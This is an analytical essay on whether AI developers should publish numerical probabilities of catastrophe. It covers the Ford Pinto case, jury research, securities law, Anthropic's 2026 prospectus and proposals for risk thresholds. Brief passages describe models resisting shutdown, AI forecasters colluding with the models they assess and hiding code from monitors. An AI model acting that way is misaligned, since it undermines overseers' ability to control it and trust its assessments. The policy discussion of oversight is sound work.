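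Forecasts of smaller events can also help show whose forecasts of larger ones deserve more trust. Suppose a sceptic gives a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down a national power grid within three years, and a more worried forecaster gives 40%. If the attack happens, the evidence favours the worried forecaster by 40 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the sceptic by only 99 to 60, so the sceptic would need several such successes to gain a comparable advantage. Either result would test the beliefs about AI and its users that lie behind the forecasters' estimates of extinction risk, though neither would prove anything about extinction itself.

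Forecasters have so far repeatedly underestimated how fast AI improves, an error that Narayanan and Kapoor, who worried about exaggerated risk, did not expect. The panel's risk estimates depend heavily on that speed. The institute's median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Someone who thinks forecasters are making the same mistake again therefore has reason to move from the panel's 0.3% towards 1%.

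## Numbers as evidence in court: the Ford Pinto case and Anthropic's prospectus

A forecasting institute that publishes a bad estimate of AI risk may lose some of its reputation, but an AI company may also have to defend any estimate it publishes in court, because people harmed by its models could argue that it knew of the danger and went ahead. The most famous company estimate of this kind is Ford's supposed calculation that compensating burn victims would cost less than making its Pinto car safer.

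### The Ford memo

In 1973, two Ford engineers, Grush and Saunby, estimated the costs and benefits of a proposed federal rule on fuel leaks in vehicle rollovers.

| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
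| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Changes to cars and light trucks | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

The costs were almost three times the benefits, and Ford opposed the rule. If the engineers had valued each death at more than about $690,000 and left the other figures unchanged, the benefits would have exceeded the costs.

In the popular story, Ford used this calculation to decide against fixing the Pinto, whose fuel tank could burst in a rear-end collision. Some scholars have repeated this story, including MacCoun, who writes in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that Ford rejected an eleven-dollar change to each Pinto "on the basis of a benefit-cost analysis".

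Gary Schwartz, a law professor, corrected this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The memo covered rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and all the cars and light trucks sold in the US in a year, not just Pintos. Ford prepared it for the federal road safety agency, which had supplied the $200,000 value of a life. The $49.5 million was therefore an estimate of the cost to society, not of what Ford expected to pay victims. The memo also came too late to explain the design of the Pinto, which had been on sale since 1970. A WardsAuto columnist who had written about exploding Pintos later corrected himself, citing Schwartz's finding that such deaths did not run into the thousands; federal investigators had counted 27.

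### What the jury heard

The best-known Pinto lawsuit, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, followed an accident in 1972. According to the California Court of Appeal's 1981 decision, a Pinto stalled on a freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld that amount.

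The appeal court based its account of how Ford decided to sell the car on evidence of what managers had known, not on the 1973 memo. In Ford's crash tests at 21 miles an hour, the fuel tank had punctured and leaked. Changes costing $15.30 a car would have made the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles an hour. Harley Copp, the former executive in charge of the tests, testified that senior managers knew about the danger and went ahead to save money. In April 1971, engineers had also recommended that Ford save $20.9 million by waiting until 1976 to fit protective devices costing $4 to $8 a car.

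Ford's internal documents did great damage, but they didn't need to include a probability to show that the company had known of a defect and a cheap remedy. A probability might even have helped Ford. Twenty-seven deaths among more than two million Pintos is roughly one death for every 75,000 cars, which sounds much less alarming than the test-crash film the jury could watch.

The case also shows how a lawyer can reinterpret a figure. The 1971 report estimated that meeting the federal standards would cost $100 million. Ford complained on appeal that Grimshaw's lawyer had told the jury that the company saved this amount, and had asked for the same amount in punitive damages. The court wasn't sure that the lawyer had been referring to that report, and Ford had not objected at the trial. A lawyer could misuse a probability in the same way.

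### Viscusi's mock jurors

Some research suggests that jurors punish companies for calculating risks. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, asked almost 500 people eligible for jury service to consider a car accident, varying whether and how the manufacturer had analysed the risk beforehand. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had systematically weighed risk against cost, and even a sound analysis did not make such damages less likely.

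The awards also rose with the value the company had put on a life. Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis* attributes this to anchoring, in which jurors start from the company's number when they choose an award. This penalises the more careful company. If Ford's engineers had used $1 million for each death, the rule's estimated benefits would have come to about $194 million, and they would have found it worthwhile. But a company that used $1 million and then rejected a more expensive improvement could expect a larger award against it than one that had used $200,000.

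One real award fits this pattern. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over severe burns to people in a Chevrolet Malibu. The trial judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion. Viscusi writes that the jury's award arose partly because the company had explicitly analysed fire risks and the cost of design changes.

Mock jurors may behave differently from real ones, who hear both sides and discuss the case. But discussion may not help defendants. Viscusi and four colleagues described some twenty experiments in *Punitive Damages: How Juries Decide*. According to Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, they found that deliberation made awards larger and more variable. In 2008, the US Supreme Court declined to rely on this research because Exxon, the defendant in the case, had paid for some of it.

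Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, found that mock jurors' awards depended on how the company's analysis was explained at trial. In Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, a sample of state judges made fewer errors than jurors did. A developer could therefore reduce its legal risk by explaining its estimate well, and a judge might treat the estimate more fairly than a jury would.

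More importantly, these experiments involved companies that traded money against safety. They didn't test whether jurors punish a company merely for stating the chance of harm. Anthropic already says, without any numbers, that its activities pass a "societal cost-benefit test". If jurors resent companies that weigh lives against benefits, that statement could harm Anthropic in court more than a probability would.

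### How an estimate could count against an AI developer

An injured person would most likely sue for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes use Judge Learned Hand's test, under which a company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people, and a court values each life at $10 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so a safeguard that halves the risk is worth $50 million a year. Under this test, the developer's own estimate would show that it should have used the safeguard if it cost $20 million a year, but would be a defence if it cost $200 million a year.

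A developer that wrote "very low" could face the same calculation with a probability supplied by the victim's expert. If the expert said 1 in 100, the safeguard would be worth $5 billion a year, and the developer would have no earlier numerical estimate to offer in response. However, Viscusi's jurors made their worst errors in applying negligence rules when the probability was low and the loss large, so a jury might not follow either side's arithmetic.

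For punitive damages, knowledge matters more. LexPlug's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company Case Brief* gives the rule as "conscious disregard" for the "probable dangerous consequences" of selling a product with a known defect. A developer that calls a risk "very low but not negligible" has admitted knowing about it, even without giving a number. A figure of 1 in a million would help the developer argue that the consequences were not probable, while a figure of 1 in 50 would weaken that argument.

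#### Internal estimates

In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The documents that hurt Ford were internal reports. If a developer's staff have written down a probability, leaving it out of a risk report doesn't keep it out of court. A company can sometimes withhold what it prepared for its lawyers, but not the underlying facts. Fear of lawsuits is therefore a reason not to estimate risks at all, but a company that made no estimates would know less about its own models.

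The number can also come from an employee. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a victim suing a company can often use its employees' statements about their work against it, so a court might admit Hubinger's post on X even though it gave a personal view. In the Ford case, the court let Copp testify that the company had forced him out for speaking up about safety, because this helped show management's attitude.

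#### False and misleading statements

Securities law protects investors rather than victims. A company that sells shares to the public files a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and is liable if the statement contains an untrue statement of a material fact or is misleading because of something it leaves out. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that whether a fact about an uncertain event is material depends on both the event's probability and its size, so even an unlikely catastrophe can be material.

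A verbal rating such as "very low" is an opinion, and it can also mislead investors. The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion can be misleading if the speaker doesn't believe it, or omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to know. But a number makes it easier to prove that a company said one thing and believed another. If a company's safety team estimates a risk of 1 in 50 and the company publishes "1 in 10,000", the contradiction is obvious. If it publishes "low", it can say that it meant 1 in 50. This is probably the best legal argument for using words, but it protects vague companies as well as honest ones.

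California's SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements, in words or numbers, about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, which should cover an estimate that later looks wrong if the developer believed it and had sound reasons. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties would hardly deter Anthropic, whose revenue was almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Lawsuits by victims and investors are the larger threat, and California's good-faith exemption does not apply to them.

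### Anthropic's prospectus

Securities law required Anthropic to describe its risks when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It filed its registration statement publicly on 26 October. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the risks filled 93 of the document's 335 pages. In Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the Associated Press quotes the warning that advanced AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that models might resist being shut down, and that it might not be able to insure itself against a catastrophe.

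None of these reports quotes a probability of catastrophe from the filing. Journalists had covered Hubinger's "more than 10%" throughout September, so they would probably have noticed one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters report on an earlier draft, put Hubinger's figure beside the company's warning, so investors still saw a number, though Anthropic had not chosen it.

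thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk "briefly only in the passive voice" and plays down the danger. The warning is also conditional, so a company could truthfully publish it at almost any level of risk. In State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), an unsigned commentary written before the filing, the writer predicted that Anthropic would translate the danger into regulatory, reputational and legal risks to its business. That was partly right. Anthropic did name the danger to humanity, but it also wrote, for example, that developing models too quickly for its safety measures could bring "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm".

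A warning in a prospectus can mislead regardless of how precise it is. Some courts have found it misleading to say that something "may" happen when it has already happened. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned that its safeguards might be circumvented or "inadvertently disabled". Its biological filters had already been off for contractors for eleven months. Anthropic had published that fact in August, so an investor would find it hard to argue that the company had hidden it, but a company that had kept quiet could not rely on the word "may".

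Anthropic had another legal reason for caution. US law protects companies from some investor lawsuits over forecasts if the companies label the forecasts as such and explain what could make them wrong. This protection does not cover statements made in a company's first public sale of shares. A probability of catastrophe over the next year would be a forecast, so Anthropic would have taken more legal risk by printing it in the prospectus than in a later annual report.

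The verbal warning does not seem to have put investors off. Anthropic (2026) priced the shares at $83 on 18 November, the day the SEC declared the registration effective. Reuters' *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026) values the company at about $1.5 trillion and reports that investors wanted several times as many shares as it offered. This is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to a numerical estimate of the risk. Investors mainly care about losses to the company, and avoiding Anthropic's shares would not protect them if another company's model could kill everyone.

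OpenAI may list its shares as early as 2027, and its lawyers will be able to copy Anthropic's approach. *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) already treats the warning as a precedent for later listings.

Insurance may eventually give developers a reason to state numbers. An insurer that covers a $1 billion loss with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance must charge at least $100,000 a year to break even, or $10 million if the chance is 1 in 100. It can't set a price from "very low". Anthropic warned that insurers might lack the expertise and capacity to cover a catastrophe, and a developer that wanted such cover would have to help them estimate the probability.

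### Do lawyers keep the numbers out?

Lawyers helped prepare the prospectus. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) names Wilson Sonsini as the firm working on Anthropic's listing, and Cooley and Wachtell as the firms working on OpenAI's. Lawyers very likely also read the companies' risk reports before publication, and OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* specifically to meet legal requirements.

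No developer is known to have removed a probability of catastrophe on legal advice. Anthropic says it gives none because the threats are uncertain and its staff do not agree on a likelihood. State of AI argues that a candid prospectus would give plaintiffs' lawyers evidence, while a muted one would contradict the company's own staff. This is a plausible account of Anthropic's incentives, but it doesn't show what anyone at the company decided.

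In August, Anthropic disclosed the gap in its contractor filters and the disagreement among senior staff about its main rating. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that lawyers control its reports. Those admissions would be much more useful in court to a victim of a biological attack than "1 in 10,000", so if legal caution decided what Anthropic published, lawyers would have cut them first. Lawyers may still object more strongly to a number than to an account of a failure the company has since fixed, because journalists and juries remember numbers.

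### Protecting an honest estimate

A careful estimate can also help a defendant. A developer that broke a risk into parts, asked outside experts, published the range of estimates and added safeguards where the estimated risk was highest would have good evidence that it took reasonable care. Viscusi's results suggest that jurors may not give it credit for this, but a developer that made no estimate would have to explain why it released a model without one.

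Lawmakers could reduce the danger by limiting how courts use such estimates, as they have done with accident reports. In American civil lawsuits over transport accidents, neither side may use the National Transportation Safety Board's reports as evidence, so that investigators can write frankly. Victims can still sue and use the underlying facts. The nuclear industry calculates the probability of a meltdown for its reactors, but the Price-Anderson Act has limited its liability since 1957. Its example therefore doesn't show that AI companies could produce such numbers under today's law without extra legal risk.

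A similar rule for AI could bar victims from using a published probability to prove that a developer was negligent, while still letting them use test results, incident records and internal warnings. The rule would need conditions, because a developer could otherwise publish a reassuringly low figure without evidence. California's good-faith exception includes a suitable condition, which is that the statement must have been reasonable. A court could judge reasonableness by checking whether the developer had published its method and whether its staff's estimates fell within the range it gave.

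## Proposals for publishing numbers

A law that protected honest estimates would remove one reason for developers to withhold them. Developers would still have to decide who should estimate the risk, how much to publish and what to do if the figure was too high.

### A limit fixed in advance

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that developers state how much risk they will accept before they estimate how much their models pose. The limit would combine the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a developer might require that a model not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

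They don't want developers to decide releases by this limit alone yet, because risk estimates are too unreliable. They mainly want developers to use it to set the capability levels at which safeguards are required. Suppose Acme accepts an added risk of at most 1 in 10,000 a year of a biological attack that kills 10,000 people. It estimates that a model giving novices partial help would add 1 in 50,000, and one guiding them through the whole process would add 1 in 2,000. Acme therefore sets its capability level between the two and requires safeguards that remove at least 80% of the risk from the stronger model. Its staff then only have to test what each new model can do, which takes days or weeks.

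This partly answers the objection that nobody can check an estimate of a rare catastrophe, since everyday decisions depend on test results. It also gives a reason for setting the capability level at a particular point. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to.

Setting the limit first makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable, but gives it a stronger incentive to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to use outside assessors and ask different people about different steps of an attack. An assessor who wants a low total could then distort only one step. But if five assessors were all too optimistic and each put their step 20% too low, the total would still be only about a third of what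 it should be.

A company could also weaken its limit by redefining what the limit covers. If Acme applied its limit of 1 in 10,000 separately to five kinds of biological attack, it would be accepting up to 5 in 10,000. American rocket launch rules once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three, which left the total about the same. The period an estimate covers matters too. Koessler and colleagues note that 12 months would suit companies' planning, but someone might take several years to develop a biological weapon, and the harm would then fall outside the estimate.

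Other industries set very different limits on risk, so there is no obvious one to copy. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, limits across industries and countries range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between such limits, regulators commonly expect a company to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This approach can work with rough figures. If an estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year were ten times too high or too low, the true risk would still be within the two British limits.

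Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set the limit, because setting it means weighing lives against benefits. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes that public authorities set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, finds that no major jurisdiction has done so. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored also did badly on defining a tolerance, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes phrases such as "meaningful uplift" as too loose for consistent enforcement.

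### One limit for several companies

A company that keeps to its own limit might still be accepting far more risk than its rivals. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for a common minimum by translating companies' cyber thresholds into expected harm in dollars a year. It calculates the harm that AI adds much as SaferAI did for ransomware, then multiplies it by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model online, lower if only vetted customers can, and possibly higher if anyone can download and alter the model.

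For a model about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, the central figures imply that a public release would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year, compared with about $500 billion of cybercrime without AI. To bring the added harm below $1 billion, the company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. The $500 billion figure could be anywhere from $100 billion, which would change the 1.5% to 7.5%, to $1 trillion, which would change it to 0.75%.

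Anterola and colleagues chose these inputs themselves, as illustrations. They also note that their $1 billion figure comes from California's law, which counts the damage from one incident, while their model adds up a year of mostly smaller attacks. The calculation is most useful for showing an auditor what to measure, such as how often identity checks admit the wrong people and how often attackers get past monitoring. Anterola and colleagues decided that the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support any figure.

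The proposed minimum for cyberattacks doesn't depend on the dollar estimates. A developer would run its model a fixed number of times, with a fixed computing budget, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It would have to add safeguards once the model's success rate was distinguishable from zero. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while earlier models never did.

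Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, to stop one lucky run from deciding the matter. But with the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose, a single success in any number of runs meets this requirement. Developers could also benefit from doing too few runs, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten runs in a row.

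Outsiders could already check much of this, but nobody could enforce it. California, for example, penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, but not for missing a standard shared with other companies.

### Forecasts that trigger a pause

Capability tests can detect a dangerous ability only once a model has it. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, wants regulators to act earlier, based on forecasts. A government agency, or a body working for it, would run several AI forecasting models with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would separately estimate the chance of specified disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the developer continued as planned.

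Forecasts for different periods would show how urgent the danger was. Suppose the forecasts for a biological disaster were 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.3% and 2%, with the last two covering six months and a year. About 85% of the year's risk would then fall in the last six months, which would give the regulator some time to act.

A forecast above a set level would trigger regulatory action, most naturally a pause in developing more advanced models. Auditors would then examine the company, which could resume development once the forecast risk of doing so had fallen and stayed lower for a fixed period. The pause would have a clear condition for ending, which OpenAI's capability levels don't provide.

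Abaluck defines the events as precisely as a betting market would. His example is the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people anywhere in the world by 1 June 2029, given that OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, to the general public before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. Access to GPT-7 must also be a necessary or substantial cause. This definition covers nearly everything in Acme's sentence about residual risk.

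Before regulators relied on the forecasting models, the models would have to perform well against human forecasters on events that happen often, such as model releases, test results and smaller security incidents. Until the models matched the best human forecasters, those forecasters would supplement the models' forecasts with their own, made less often.

Developers would have a reason to hide information from such a system, so Abaluck proposes regular audits, large fines, loss of permission to train or release models, and criminal liability. A forecasting model might also collude with the models it was assessing, so the agency would use models from several sources and not tell developers which ones. To protect trade secrets, the forecasting models would run in a secure environment and release only their probabilities, with sealed explanations for the regulator. Abaluck accepts that nobody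 can entirely prevent advanced models from hiding code from the forecasters.

The most important forecasts would be the hardest to check. If the forecasters put the chance of disaster at 12% and the regulator blocked the release, nobody would find out whether 12% was right. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at ordinary forecasts may not carry over to catastrophes, so a good record of forecasting release dates would not show that the 12% was reliable either.

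Abaluck leaves the trigger level open, saying only that a risk of extinction above 10% within the next year would require immediate action. That is far too high for the usual trigger, since Hubinger's alarming estimate of more than 10% over a decade comes to only about 1% a year. Abaluck also suggests that the headline figure might be the largest of the separate risks. With five independent risks of 4% each, the headline figure would be 4%, but the chance of at least one disaster would be about 18%. A developer could lower the headline figure by having a broad risk divided into smaller ones.

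The nearest thing that exists is AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute's website of AI models' forecasts, but its figures don't trigger any action.

### Publishing less than a full estimate

A developer that won't publish a single figure could instead publish a band that covers a factor of ten, such as 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year, which is more informative than "low". A band avoids most of the false precision of a single figure, and readers can still calculate an upper limit on the total. Eight risks in that band add up to no more than 1 in 1,250 a year, however they are related. But a risk near the bottom of the band could rise ninefold without leaving it, while one near the top could leave it after rising by 10%. Developers would also be tempted to adjust their estimates to fall just below a boundary.

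A company could publish the estimates of several people, such as staff, outside reviewers and forecasters, to show how much they disagree. Anthropic's senior staff, for example, disagreed about the August rating. Someone outside the company would have to choose some of the estimators, because otherwise the company could leave out the pessimists. Even independent estimators may make the same mistake if they all rely on the company's evidence. In February, nobody working from Anthropic's list of safeguards would have known about the gap in its contractor filters.

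#### Ratios to the previous model

In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It could have added that the risk was, say, two to five times as high. A company can often compare the risks from two of its models more easily than it can estimate either one, so ratios partly answer the objection that numbers give false precision.

Koessler and colleagues want companies to state increases in risk in absolute terms, because readers can't interpret a ratio without knowing the baseline risk. Relative increases also compound quickly. If a company released four models a year, each with 1.5 times the risk of the last, the risk would rise about fivefold in one year and 130-fold in three.

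Developers can also make their models look safer by choosing a favorable baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they already measure added risk against different baselines, including human performance. A fixed rule, such as always comparing a model with the company's previous public one, would prevent this. It would also make the ratios more useful, because readers could use a credible absolute estimate for any one model to calculate the risk from all the others.

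#### Figures for a regulator or auditor

Developers could give their estimates to a regulator or auditor in confidence, and the public would learn only whether the risk was within the limit. The regulator could compare companies and add up their risks, and journalists would have no figure to take out of context. However, the public would have to trust the regulator, and a victim's lawyer could still demand the company's copy in a lawsuit.

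Outside reviewers already work with confidential evidence and publish their criticisms, as in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In a pilot study, four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, let METR assess the risk from AI agents used inside their companies. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, except where noted, no company had redacted information important to the report's conclusions. A regulator with numerical estimates could publish a similar assurance.

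#### Numbers for the measurable links only

A developer could also publish figures only for the steps it can measure, such as how often a filter misses a dangerous request, and describe the rest in words. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes basing thresholds on measurable probabilities, using Bayesian networks. These are diagrams of connected events in which each event has a probability that depends on the events leading to it. A new measurement of one event changes the estimates for every event that depends on it.

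Suppose a company's tests show that 2% of dangerous requests get past its filter, and a later test shows 6%. If nothing else changes, the estimated number of attackers who get useful answers triples, even if nobody knows how many attackers there are.

Critics of numbers should find this form the most acceptable. When Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they stressed that "being quantitative about forecasts is good" in general. But the measurable links may not be the ones that matter most. A company could publish an excellent filter score and say little about contractors whose requests never reached the filter. Readers also could not calculate the total risk, which they would need for a cost-benefit test.

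### A verdict rewritten with numbers

In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", but later withdrew that rating. Every figure in the rewritten version below is invented.

> We put the chance at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 that, from 1 March 2026 to 28 February 2027, people outside the company will use our current models to carry out a chemical or biological attack with a known agent that kills at least 1,000 people anywhere in the world. We count only attacks that they could not have carried out with other developers' models. Five estimators, two of them from outside the company, gave figures from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 4,000. Our own estimate is 1 in 13,000. It would be 1 in 20,000 if our filters covered everyone outside the company, and 1 in 1,000 if more than 10,000 people could avoid them. We think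 there is a 3% chance that more than 10,000 people can. We would raise our estimate if we found such a group, or if our models doubled novices' success rate in a supervised laboratory trial. We would lower it if outside experts spent 2,000 hours trying to get past the filters and failed.

The 1 in 13,000 comes from weighting the two cases by their probabilities, since 0.97 × 1/20,000 + 0.03 × 1/1,000 is about 0.00008.

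The real gap in Anthropic's filters involved about 50,000 contractors, so it would have met the first condition for raising the estimate. In its next report, the company would have to correct the old figure and give a new one. The table shows how it might do this, again with invented figures.

| | Published in February | February risk, corrected in August | New estimate for the year from September |
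|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a large group can avoid the filters | 3% | 100% | 25% |
| Risk if such a group exists | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Risk if it doesn't | 1 in 20,000 | Not needed | 1 in 20,000 |
| Overall risk | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 3,500 |

In the corrected column, the risk from the group is only 1 in 2,000 because the company has searched the old conversations and found no clear misuse. The company has closed the gap, but it thinks there is a 25% chance of another one in the coming year because it missed the first.

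Readers would learn that the February figure was more than six times too low, and that the risk has fallen since the company closed the gap but is still almost four times that figure. Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" showed only that the first verdict had been too favourable. The bands alone would not have shown the fall either, because 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 3,500 are in the same band, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

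The comparison depends on the company keeping the event, the 12-month period and the 1,000 deaths the same. If it changed one of them, it could publish numbers under both the old and new definitions once, so that readers could tell a change in risk from a change in definition.

Only the 3% figure could be checked against events within months. One bad outcome would prove little, but if the company made twenty independent claims of this kind and its figures were right, the chance of three or more bad outcomes would be only about 2%.

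The rewritten verdict does not reduce the legal risk. After an attack, a victim's lawyer could tell a jury that the company had published a risk of 1 in 13,000 when, by its own later calculation, the risk was 1 in 2,000.
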